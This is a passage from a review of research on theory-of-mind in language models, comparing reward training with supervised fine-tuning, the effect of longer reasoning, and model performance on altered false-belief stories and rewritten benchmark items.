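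*Mechanist* (2026) studies models as small as one billion parameters. It identifies "belief heads", parts of the model that help it distinguish a fact from what someone believes about it. But in those tests, the text states what the person believes, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what the person saw.

A model with a collapsed trace may therefore still track beliefs internally, though nobody has shown that the collapsed models do. Looking for lookbacks in the same model before and after reward training would give better evidence, but no published study appears to have done this. *Mechanist* follows its belief heads as they form, but only during pretraining, when a model first learns from ordinary text. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) examines what reinforcement learning changes inside models, but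 not how they track beliefs. According to that paper, most research on the inner workings of language models ignores how the models were trained.

The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters is a suitable model. It is one of the three in which Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks, and Oh and colleagues used it as a starting point for reward training. Researchers would still need new pairs of stories in which characters leave the room and objects move while they are away. They could then test whether the trained model's answer changes when they alter its internal record of who was present, or only when they alter its record of the order of events.

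## Whether writing out more reasoning raises accuracy

A model can reach an answer without writing out any reasoning, so written reasoning may not improve its score. Some researchers have studied this by training the same model with and without written reasoning. Others took models that already reason at length and varied how much they wrote.

### Training on bare answers

Lu and colleagues also gave the same five models supervised fine-tuning on bare answers, using the same 3,200 questions as in their reward training.

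| Model | Hi-ToM, reward | Hi-ToM, supervised | Fourth order, reward | Fourth order, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 70.83% | 81.00% | 85.83% | 88.17% |
| 1.5B | 79.17% | 80.50% | 89.33% | 86.17% |
| 3B | 81.17% | 87.00% | 88.17% | 92.67% |
| 7B | 83.33% | 87.33% | 82.83% | 94.00% |
| 7B-1M | 84.50% | 86.50% | 94.50% | 93.67% |

Supervised fine-tuning did better for all five models on Hi-ToM and for three of the five on fourth-order questions. With ToMi and the two versions of ExploreToM included, it did better in 18 of 25 comparisons.

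Many of these gaps are too small to mean much. The 0.5B model's lead on fourth-order questions is 14 questions out of 600. Training runs also seem to vary a lot. When Lu and colleagues repeated the supervised training with fewer examples, the 7B-1M model scored 86% on fourth-order questions after 800 examples, 65% after 1,600 and 94% after 3,200. Extra data should not lower a model's score by 20 points, so a single run may not reliably show what a method can do. Still, the results show that training on bare answers is enough to match reward training on these stories. With 800 examples, the supervised 7B model scored 89% on fourth-order questions, six points more than the reward-trained 7B model with all 3,200.

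Lu and colleagues changed their paper's argument between versions. They first released it in April 2025 as *ToM-RL*, concluding that reinforcement learning had improved theory-of-mind reasoning in small models and that this challenged the assumption that only massive models are good at it. They already suspected that the datasets contained shortcuts, because the smaller models' responses had shrunk during training. By the third version, in May, they had changed the title to ask whether theory-of-mind benchmarks need explicit reasoning. In the abstract, they still credited reward training with producing belief tracking in the 7B models, but now stressed that supervised fine-tuning often did as well or better, and that models might be able to solve the benchmarks without simulating anyone's mental state.

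The early version also reports that the 7B model started to recheck its steps partway through training, writing "To ensure accuracy, let's recheck" before going back over who had moved a flashlight. By the end of training it had stopped. Lu and colleagues suggest that the questions could be answered directly, so the rewards did not encourage further checking.

### Rewarding answers with and without reasoning

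Lu and colleagues' comparison changes both the training method and whether the model reasons before it answers. Zhong and colleagues separated the two by adding a third kind of training, in which they prompted the model for only the answer and rewarded it when the answer was right.

| Training and test stories | Model | Supervised, bare answers | Reward, no reasoning | Reward, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
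| OpenToM | 3B | 77.4% | 60.1% | 83.0% |
| OpenToM | 7B | 83.1% | 78.7% | 89.1% |
| ToMATO | 7B | 87.9% | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| ExploreToM | 3B | 96.4% | 95.8% | 93.2% |
| ExploreToM | 7B | 95.8% | 96.1% | 94.3% |

Reward training with reasoning ranked first on OpenToM and ToMATO, which had passed the audit for shortcuts, and last on ExploreToM, which had failed it. Zhong and colleagues think this difference between datasets largely explains why Lu and colleagues got a different result. Lu and colleagues trained on Hi-ToM-style stories and on ExploreToM, where a model can learn a simple rule from the answers alone and gains nothing by writing out steps. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the questions in cleaner data require logical steps that are hard to follow without writing them down.

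The OpenToM scores are averages over seven types of question, and the types differ a lot. These are the results for the 7B model:

| Question type | Untrained | Supervised | Reward, no reasoning | Reward, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in its original place? First order | 49% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Still in its original place? Second order | 51% | 85% | 84% | 91% |
| Exact location, first order | 48% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
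| Exact location, second order | 33% | 68% | 71% | 85% |
| Multi-step inference, first order | 55% | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| Multi-step inference, second order | 53% | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| Attitude | 36% | 65% | 36% | 76% |

Writing out reasoning barely changed accuracy on first-order questions. It helped on second-order questions, especially those about an exact location, and helped by far the most on attitude questions, which account for more than half of the gap between reinforcement learning with and without reasoning. Excluding attitude questions, average accuracy is 91.3% for reinforcement learning with reasoning, 85.8% for reinforcement learning without it, and 86.2% for supervised fine-tuning.

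The 36% on attitude is odd because it equals the model's score before any training and is close to what guessing among three options would give, yet supervised fine-tuning reached 65%, also without written reasoning. So the model could learn a good deal about attitude from answers alone, but reward training without reasoning did not teach it. The 3B model shows the same pattern on first-order multi-step questions, where it scored 53% before training, 56% after reward training without reasoning and 88% after supervised fine-tuning.

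A likely cause is that GRPO gets no training signal from a question when all the sampled responses score the same. A model that answers straight away may give the same answer every time. Zhong and colleagues sampled eight responses per question, so if a model had a 2% chance of picking the right option, 85% of its groups of eight would contain no correct response. Reasoning first can lead to different answers across the samples. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't need this variety because it supplies the right answer every time. Some of the benefit of reasoning may therefore come from the variety it adds during training rather than from the reasoning steps themselves. Zhong and colleagues could check this by reporting how often the eight responses disagreed.

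Supervised fine-tuning is the better baseline here because it trains models on answers without reasoning. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning scored six points higher than supervised fine-tuning on OpenToM and two points higher on ToMATO. On OpenToM, both methods scored 95% on first-order questions, but on second-order questions reinforcement learning with reasoning scored 88% and supervised fine-tuning scored 77%. On ToMATO, supervised fine-tuning scored slightly higher on questions about emotion.

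### Do shortcuts explain the disagreement?

Reasoning did not help on ExploreToM, which would be expected if shortcuts made the difference, since that dataset has them. But all the trained models scored above 93% there, which left little room for improvement. Reasoning also made almost no difference on the first-order location questions in OpenToM, a dataset that passed the audit. Both results fit a simpler explanation, that written reasoning helps on questions a model still gets wrong after training on answers alone. A model might already get a question right because it has learned a shortcut or because the question is easy.

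Zhong and colleagues' three-way comparison also leaves out Hi-ToM as training data, though most of Lu and colleagues' training questions were of that kind.

The studies also differ in their learning rates, which could matter as much. Lu and colleagues used 0.00001 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.0000005 for reward training, while Zhong and colleagues used 0.000001 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.00002 for reward training. In each study, the method that did better in the main results had a learning rate 20 times as high as the other's. The two methods don't need the same rate, so this doesn't prove that either comparison was unfair. But the lower rate may have kept Zhong and colleagues' supervised models from learning all they could from OpenToM, and Lu and colleagues' reward-trained models from learning all they could from Hi-ToM.

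The ExploreToM results suggest that learning rates don't fully explain the differences between training methods. Zhong and colleagues list one set of rates for all their experiments, and supervised fine-tuning still scored higher than reward training with reasoning on ExploreToM, despite its much lower rate. To find out how much the rates matter on harder questions, researchers would have to try several for each method on the same data.

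### Models that already reason at length

The models in these training studies write a few sentences or paragraphs before they answer. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 can write thousands of words, because their developers trained them to think before answering. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models and four ordinary ones on three theory-of-mind benchmarks, without training them further.

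| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7% → 74.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 79.7% → 81.8% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7% → 54.7% | 82.2% → 79.2% | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

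The reasoning models did better in every pair on ToMBench and worse in every pair on ToMATO. On Hi-ToM, they did worse in three of the five comparisons, and they fell furthest behind on higher-order questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 76% on first-order questions, compared with 65% for DeepSeek-V3, but only 20% on fourth-order questions, compared with 61%. Only the two Qwen3 pairs use the same model for both scores, while the models in the other pairs differ in more than how much reasoning they write out.

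Gong and colleagues then varied the amount of reasoning within a single model, OpenAI's o3, by changing its reasoning-effort setting. On Hi-ToM, o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest setting and 69.3% at the highest, or about 174 fewer correct answers out of 1,200. On ToMATO and ToMBench, the setting made little difference.

For open models, the researchers capped the thinking directly by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker after a set number of tokens to force an answer. With a cap of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on Hi-ToM, well above its scores with unlimited thinking and with none. The effect was much smaller on ToMATO, where a cap of 1,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B from 71.4% to 72.8%, still just below its score with thinking turned off. The best cap depended on both the model and the benchmark.

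Prompting models to think step by step raised accuracy on Hi-ToM from 66.5% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3, and from 52.5% to 64.7% for Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off. Gong and colleagues concluded that a moderate amount of reasoning works better than none or a lot.

### Too much thinking or no answer?

The first evidence was that wrong answers tend to be long. DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM cluster in responses of around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, while its correct responses are mostly shorter. This is weak evidence that length causes errors, because harder questions lead to both longer responses and more wrong answers. The longest wrong responses were mostly to higher-order questions. The experiments with effort settings and caps avoid this problem because they give the model the same questions each time.

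Limits on output length could also have affected all of these experiments. Gong and colleagues state that they limited every model's output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the limit. At roughly four to five characters per token of English text, that is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the same range where DeepSeek-R1's errors are concentrated. If the limit applied to its reasoning, many of those responses may have been cut off before reaching an answer, and they would count as wrong even if the reasoning was good.

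A fairly small share of unfinished responses could produce these results. If 21% of DeepSeek-R1's responses had no answer, its accuracy on the rest would match DeepSeek-V3's overall score. For o3, the drop from low to high effort could be explained if about 17% of the high-effort responses were unfinished. OpenAI's output limit for o3 covers hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer, so if the limit was in force, o3 would have reached it more often at higher effort.

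The caps are open to the same doubt because they both shorten the reasoning and make sure that the model answers. Qwen3-32B did best on Hi-ToM with a cap of 2,000 tokens, only 48 below the stated limit. If its "unlimited" run really stopped at 2,048 tokens, the two runs contained almost the same amount of reasoning, and the gain came from making sure that the model answered.

The paper's appendices don't settle this question. The reproducibility appendix refers back to the same list of settings, which does not identify the models whose limit could not be adjusted. If DeepSeek-R1 and o3 were among them, unfinished answers would not explain their results. Counting the responses without an answer, or repeating the run with a much higher limit, would show how much of the effect remains after accounting for unfinished answers.

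Gong and colleagues offer a different explanation. In their account, mathematical reasoning has intermediate steps a model can check and reasoning about minds does not, so long deliberation adds noise and overwrites correct first impressions. Their own results fit this poorly. Extra effort did clear harm only on Hi-ToM, whose scripted stories make it the most checkable of the three benchmarks. The effort setting hardly mattered on ToMATO and ToMBench, which ask about feelings and intentions in ordinary situations.

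Hi-ToM might also be a special case because its stories with several rounds leave open what characters in the waiting room should conclude. A model that reasons for longer may consider possibilities that the script doesn't cover and abandon the stored answer. Nobody has checked whether the wrong answers at high effort follow this pattern.

### Slow-to-Fast

No single cap suited every model, so Gong and colleagues tried to use the reasoning itself to decide when to stop. Reasoning models often write "wait" when they are about to recheck a step or change approach. A method called Slow-to-Fast counts these words and replaces the third "wait" with a fixed sentence that pushes the model to answer.

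| Model | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1% → 55.7% | 64.8% → 70.0% | 72.9% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.0% → 68.2% | 71.4% → 72.4% | 77.5% → 77.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.3% → 39.7% | 49.0% → 50.5% | 55.9% → 56.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1% → 70.1% | 70.6% → 70.8% | 77.3% → 76.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.6% → 45.1% | 58.6% → 57.8% | 65.5% → 62.6% |

The three "R1-Distill" models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Slow-to-Fast clearly improved four of the five models on Hi-ToM. It made little difference on the other benchmarks, except that Qwen3-8B gained five points on ToMATO.

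A plain token cap did at least as well as Slow-to-Fast. On ToMATO, Qwen3-32B scored 72.4% with Slow-to-Fast and 72.8% with the 1,000-token cap. The gap was much wider on Hi-ToM, where Qwen3-8B scored 55.7% with Slow-to-Fast, about the same as with thinking turned off, and 70.6% with the 1,500-token cap. A wide gap would be expected if unfinished answers were the main problem on Hi-ToM, because a cap forces an answer in every long response, while Slow-to-Fast misses those that run on without a third "wait". The experiment has no control that stops the model at a random point after a similar amount of thinking, so it can't show that "wait" is a good sign that reasoning has gone wrong.

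One argument for adjusting the amount of thinking to each question is that a model may answer some questions correctly only with thinking turned on and others only with it turned off. Out of 240 fourth-order questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with thinking on and 39 only with it off. Always choosing the right mode for each question would therefore give 61% accuracy, compared with 45% for thinking always on and 40% for always off. But small changes to a prompt can also change which questions a model gets right, and Gong and colleagues don't report how much two versions of the same mode would differ.

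### Evidence from newer models

Later tests on stronger models do not show that more thinking generally lowers accuracy. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn gave Anthropic's Claude a set of psychological tests with its thinking turned on and off. On questions about stories with several layers of mental states, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without. On 14 questions about slightly altered false-belief stories, it earned 71% of the available points with thinking and 50% without. Thinking made no difference on a third test, which covered lies, jokes and sarcasm.

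In one of the altered stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes a label, then reads the words "nike shoes" on it. Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When de Haan and colleagues asked why, it wrote that Jake had packed the toys himself and corrected its answer. They think reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, but does not give it a new kind of theory of mind. However, the tests are very small and the stories are short. None resembles the fourth-order Hi-ToM questions with 15 options, on which Gong and colleagues found that more reasoning was harmful.

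*OmniToM* (2026) found that more reasoning had almost no effect on accuracy. In a check on 21 stories, GPT-5 labelled characters' beliefs with 92.0% accuracy at low reasoning effort and 92.5% at medium effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92.9% with thinking and 93.0% without. The task was to sort beliefs into categories, which may require less deliberation than working out an answer.

The most careful experiment on thinking length tests a related skill, understanding what a speaker means. For example, "some students passed" usually suggests that not all of them did, but it is still literally true if everyone passed. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, varied the amount of thinking in 40 open models and several closed ones. In 30 of the 40 open models, more thinking led to more literal readings of "some", "or" or both.

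Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" 37 percentage points more often with 128 tokens of thinking than with none, but 22 points less often with 1,024 tokens. The researchers made the model answer at each of these budgets, so unfinished responses do not explain the reversal. This supports Gong and colleagues' idea that long thinking can overturn an early reading, although the literal reading of "some" is not a mistake in the way that a wrong location is. More thinking raised the same model's accuracy on indirect answers, whose meaning depends on the situation, by 17.5 points on one dataset. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, thinking made the everyday reading of "some" more common.

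The content of the reasoning can greatly affect accuracy, even for the strongest of these models. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested four recent models on 1,800 higher-order questions in September 2026, without extended thinking. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1%, Gemini 3 Flash 57.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.6%. SimToM, which first filters the story down to what a character knows, raised no model's score by more than a tenth of a point and lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by 17 points. HOPTRACE, a more structured method, raised all four scores to between 70% and 73%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had trailed the others by at least 12 points, did about as well as the rest.

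## Tests on altered stories and questions

Researchers can also investigate how a model reaches its answers by changing one detail of a story and asking the question again. A model that tracks beliefs should change its answer if the detail affects what a character believes, and keep the same answer otherwise.

Zhong and colleagues describe an OpenToM story that shows how this could work. Joseph and Sergio see a banana in a bedroom cupboard. Joseph goes out, then comes back in time to see Sergio move the banana to the kitchen. The question is whether Joseph thinks Sergio thinks the banana is still in its original place.

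| Change to the story | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Joseph comes back after the move and misses it | Yes |
| Joseph hates bananas instead of liking them | No |
| The banana becomes an orange | No |

A model that always answered "no" would be right in three of these four cases, as would one that followed the rule "if someone moved the object, answer no". A model that changed its answer whenever the text changed would get the first two right and the last two wrong. A test therefore needs both kinds of change to rule out all three shortcuts.

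Zhong and colleagues ran such tests on models trained specifically on questions about mental states. The other studies in this area used general-purpose models. Some of these had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but not on false-belief stories in particular, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about what a small model learns from training on such stories.

### Sam and the transparent bag

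In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could solve standard false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested the same model on slightly altered versions of Kosinski's stories.

In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the word for what Sam believes is in the bag. Ullman then changed the story so that the bag was made of transparent plastic. Sam should now believe that it contains popcorn, but the model still gave "chocolate" 95%. In other versions, it gave "chocolate" 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

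GPT-3.5 also failed when Ullman changed only the question. In the story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model gave the basket a 99% probability, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

An irrelevant detail could also change the answer. After the story about the transparent bag, Ullman had the model complete the sentence "She loves eating". It favoured "popcorn", at 58%. An earlier version of the paper had reported "chocolate", apparently because the prompt had an extra space before one of the sentences. With that space, "chocolate" got 53%.

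Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right and then fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. The comparison works only if the altered story needs the same skill as the original. A model might track beliefs well but fail because it has not learned that people can see through clear plastic. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained only on text have never seen a transparent bag. Ullman also accepted that some of the errors might come from a poor grasp of the scene. That explanation is less likely for the question about Mark, which requires no knowledge of materials.

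### Newer models on newly written alterations

GPT-4 also failed on transparent containers when Shapira and colleagues tested it later in 2023. Recent reasoning models do much better on some versions of the test. Because Ullman's stories had been public for years and could have been in the training data, de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. They gave two points for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and one point if the reasoning came close or the model corrected itself when asked to explain. The table shows the share of available points earned on each story's two questions.

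| Alteration | Claude, thinking | Claude, no thinking | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through box with a misleading label | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Character can't read the sign | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Trusted friend reveals the contents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Character wrote the misleading label | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
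| Object moved between transparent containers | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Object moved "on" containers, not "in" them | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Character learns of the move by phone | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All five models got full marks on the unaltered Sally-Anne stories, except that Grok-3-mini scored 67% on the second-order ones. On the altered stories, they scored between 50% and 71% overall, and most of the lost points came from the two stories in which the object is in plain view.

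In one altered story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. He should be able to see the flower, but every model answered that he would expect it on the chest. The summary of Claude's reasoning describes the story as a classic false-belief task and doesn't mention what Adu can see when he walks in. De Haan and colleagues think the problem is hard for language models because it requires picturing the scene.

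The wording of the story may also have caused the wrong answers. In Ullman's version, the character looks around the room when he returns, but the new version mentions only that Adu enters and doesn't know what happened while he was away. One of the two questions is where he "will look for" the flower, which suggests he hasn't seen it yet. A careful reader could take the question to be about the moment he comes in, when "the chest" would be a reasonable answer. Adding a sentence in which Adu looks around would make the test clearer. GPT-3.5 got Ullman's version wrong even with such a sentence, but GPT-3.5 was a much weaker model.

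### Does reasoning add a skill or make one more reliable?

Claude did at least as well with thinking as without it on all 14 questions. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds reliability rather than a new kind of theory of mind. They base this partly on work by Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that reward training makes models more likely to produce right answers that the original model could already produce on some attempts.

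The scores on altered stories fit this explanation but don't test it. A direct test would sample many answers from a model before and after reward training. If the original model got a question right at least once in, say, 100 attempts, the training would have made an existing ability more dependable, but if it never did, the training may have added a new one. De Haan and colleagues recommend such an experiment for future work. They also caution that Claude with its thinking turned off is not the same as Claude before its reasoning training, a version Anthropic has not released.

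The paper cites another group's benchmark scores as further support, but some of them are evidence against its conclusion. The scores are for ParaphrasedToMi, which rewords ToMi's stories to remove accidental clues. The benchmark includes both false-belief and true-belief stories, so a model can do well on both kinds only if its answer depends on whether the character's belief is out of date.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
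|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With less reasoning, OpenAI's o3-mini got about two thirds of both the false-belief and the true-belief questions right. With more reasoning, it got nearly all the false-belief questions right but most of the true-belief ones wrong, so its average hardly changed. It may have come to treat almost every story as one in which the character has missed something, much as GPT-3.5 did with Mark and the cat. Anyone who looked only at the false-belief questions would conclude that more reasoning had nearly perfected its theory of mind.

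The pattern is not universal, since o1 improved on true-belief questions with more effort. ToMi stories also don't always make clear who saw what, so some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible.

### When written reasoning helps and when it harms

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, wrote a larger set of altered stories by hand. The set has seven scenarios and up to ten altered versions of each, using five of Ullman's alterations and five new ones. Variations on the questions bring the total to 1,088 items, most of them control questions, such as where an object really is.

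The researchers tested six open models with 33 to 132 billion parameters, first asking for just the answer and then for written reasoning as well. They left out models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, because the tests required reasoning in a fixed format. The table gives average accuracy on the false-belief questions.

| Alteration | Example | Answer only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
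| None | A bag of sweets has the label "vegetables" | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Irrelevant details | Other objects lie next to the container | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| Question about another character | What does Carl believe? | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| Unreliable informant | A sister who usually lies names the contents | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Transparent container | The character can see the sweets | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| Character filled or labelled the container | Charlie put the mangos in himself | 45.9% | 50.4% |
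| Expectation from the past | The bag has always contained sweets | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| Unreadable label | Charlie can't read | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| "On" instead of "in" | The mangos are on the box | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| Object changes by itself | Green mangos turn red without Charlie knowing | 55.7% | 43.6% |
| Belief based on preferences | Esther expects a gift she would like | 37.6% | 25.5% |

When the models gave only an answer, irrelevant details barely changed their accuracy, as expected if the models track beliefs. Most alterations that affect a character's belief lowered accuracy a lot, but when the question was about another character, the models did slightly better than on the original stories.

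Written reasoning helped most in stories with an unreliable informant, where all six models improved. It lowered accuracy most when an object changed by itself or a belief depended on preferences. In one preference story, Esther has told her parents that she loves chocolate truffles and dislikes licorice. They give her a closed box with a card saying that she will like the present. The box contains licorice, but she should expect truffles. With written reasoning, the models answered only about a quarter of such questions correctly. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so they chose wrong answers more often than chance would predict, perhaps by naming what was really in the box.

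Nickel and colleagues suggest that details from early in the story lose their influence as the models write more steps. That suggestion doesn't fit well with the unreliable informant case, because the sister's habit of lying is also an early detail.

The format of the reasoning may be part of the problem, because the models had to write down what the character believed after every sentence. When a story mentions that Charlie can't read, his belief about the box doesn't change, so there is nothing new to write. A model that later relies on its list of beliefs could easily miss that Charlie can't read the label. Reasoning in ordinary prose would leave room to note this. Nickel and colleagues could test this explanation by letting the same models reason freely about the same stories.

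The effect also varied by model, which these averages don't show. With written reasoning, Llama-3-70B, the most accurate of the six, scored higher on six of the ten types of altered story and the same on the other four. This agrees with Claude's results and suggests that written reasoning may mostly harm weaker models. But the samples are very small. Each model answered at most 14 false-belief questions per alteration, and Llama-3-70B's improvement on transparent containers, from 43% to 57%, is a difference of two questions.

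Nickel and colleagues also checked each list of beliefs against a version written by people. Correct lists tended to go with correct answers, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.58 across the six models. They take this as evidence that the answers mostly depend on the reasoning. However, a list counts as correct only if its last entry is correct, and on a false-belief question that entry is usually the answer itself, so some correlation is built in. Easy stories would add to the correlation, because a model is likely to get both the list and the answer right.

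### Counterfactual rewrites of OpenToM and ToMATO

Zhong and colleagues tested their trained models on "counterfactual rewrites" of stories. They had GPT-5 find the words in a story that determine the answer, change them so that a different answer became correct, and check that the story still made sense. They compared the accuracy of three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on the original and rewritten stories.

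| Dataset | Model | Original | Rewritten | Drop in points | Flip-consistency bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | Untrained | 45.00% | 46.00% | None | 0% |
| OpenToM | Supervised, bare answers | 83.14% | 66.00% | 17.14 | 59.11% |
| OpenToM | Reward, with reasoning | 89.14% | 81.24% | 7.90 | 78.95% |
| ToMATO | Untrained | 69.00% | 68.00% | 1.00 | 53.62% |
| ToMATO | Supervised, bare answers | 87.92% | 73.80% | 14.12 | 70.20% |
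| ToMATO | Reward, with reasoning | 90.00% | 85.33% | 4.67 | 83.70% |

On both datasets, the reward-trained model lost less than half as much accuracy as the supervised one. The untrained model's accuracy barely changed, but it was already low on OpenToM.

The last column estimates how often a model that got the original right also got the rewritten version right. It is a lower bound, calculated from the two accuracy scores:

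(original accuracy + altered accuracy − 1) / original accuracy

In 10,000 hypothetical pairs of OpenToM stories, the reward-trained model would get 8,914 originals right and 1,876 rewritten versions wrong. In the worst case, all 1,876 mistakes would fall on pairs whose original it got right, leaving 7,038 pairs with both versions right. The model would then get the rewritten version right in about 78.95% (7,038 / 8,914) of the pairs whose original it got right.

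In the best case, every correct answer to a rewritten story belongs to a pair whose original was also answered correctly, and the share is 8,124 / 8,914 ≈ 91.1%. The true figure is therefore between 79.0% and 91.1% for the reward-trained model, and between 59.1% and 79.4% for the supervised model. On ToMATO, the ranges are 83.7% to 94.8% for the reward-trained model and 70.2% to 83.9% for the supervised model. In both cases, the two models' ranges overlap by less than half a percentage point, so if the scores cover the same pairs, the reward-trained model was almost certainly more consistent.

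It isn't clear that the original and altered scores cover the same questions. The two trained models' original scores are identical to their scores on the full test sets, while the untrained model's original scores differ slightly from those Zhong and colleagues report elsewhere. If GPT-5 could rewrite only some of the questions, those may have been harder or easier than the rest, and the bound would not be valid. With matched pairs, the researchers could have counted how often both answers were right instead of using a bound.

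When checked by hand, most of the reward-trained model's mistakes turned out to come from rewrites that left the correct answer unclear. Removing these cases made its drop in score smaller. The same cases may have lowered the supervised model's score, so a fair comparison would remove them for both models.

The rewrites also test different things depending on which words changed. Zhong and colleagues give only one example, replacing "like" with "dislike". That change matters for a question about attitude, such as how Matthew feels when someone moves his banana out of reach. A model has to connect his preference with the event, which is part of theory of mind, but it doesn't have to work out who saw what. It could get some of these questions right from the word "dislike" alone. In the story about Joseph and Sergio, the same change should make no difference. To test belief tracking, a rewrite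 would have to change what Joseph saw, and the results are not broken down to show how many rewrites did this.

Zhong and colleagues also did not run the rewrites on models trained with rewards but without written reasoning, so the smaller drop could come from the rewards, the reasoning or both. They used only OpenToM and ToMATO, which had passed their audit for shortcuts. A model trained on ExploreToM, which failed the audit, would better test whether rewritten stories can expose a shortcut.

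Zhong and colleagues also used GPT-5 to move OpenToM stories from homes to hospitals, museums and airports while keeping the logic of who knew what, a change that should not affect the answers. The reward-trained model's average fell by 0.9 points, from 89.1% to 88.2%, while the supervised model's fell by 7.1, from 83.1% to 76.0%. The reward-trained model held up better under both kinds of change, which is good evidence that it depends less on surface details than the supervised model does. However, the rewrites do not show how it works out what each character saw.

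### Removing the answer options

Researchers can also change the question without changing the story. Each Hi-ToM question normally comes with 15 answer options. Gong and colleagues removed them and had general-purpose models name the container themselves.

| Model | With 15 options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 48.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 55.7% | 51.0% |

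The two reasoning models improved by more than 14 points, while Qwen3-8B with its thinking turned off got worse. A model that tracks beliefs should give the same answer either way, because the options contain no information about who saw what.

Gong and colleagues also compared traces for the same question with and without answer options. When the options were shown, a reasoning model often jumped between them, searching for a reason to choose one. Without them, it went through the story in order. The paper calls the jumping an "option matching shortcut". The shortcuts in the dataset audit, such as "name the last container", give many right answers, but option matching seems to have made these models less accurate.

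Their other evidence is an intervention called Think-to-Match, which works as follows:

1. The model gets the story and question without the options and starts to reason.
2. When it finishes, or is about to write "wait" for the third time, the program inserts a fixed sentence followed by the options.
3. The model chooses the option that fits the reasoning it has already written.

Think-to-Match raised scores on Hi-ToM, as expected if seeing the options early disrupts reasoning. But it includes Slow-to-Fast, which cuts off long reasoning and raised Hi-ToM scores by itself, so only the gain beyond Slow-to-Fast can be due to hiding the options. In the full Hi-ToM example that Gong and colleagues print, the question is where a green pepper really is, so the example shows the model tracking an object's location, not a belief.

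### Other explanations for the gain

The models may have done better simply because there were fewer wrong answers to choose from. The green pepper story mentions only three containers, so 12 of the 15 options never appear in it. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time from all 15 options and 33% of the time from those three. A model that stuck to the story would ignore the other 12, but one confused by the long list might not. Gong and colleagues' examples of reasoning errors include choosing a container because it sounds plausible, without support from the story. To test this explanation, they could keep the multiple-choice format but list only the containers in the story. They could also count how many of the original wrong answers named a container that wasn't in the story.

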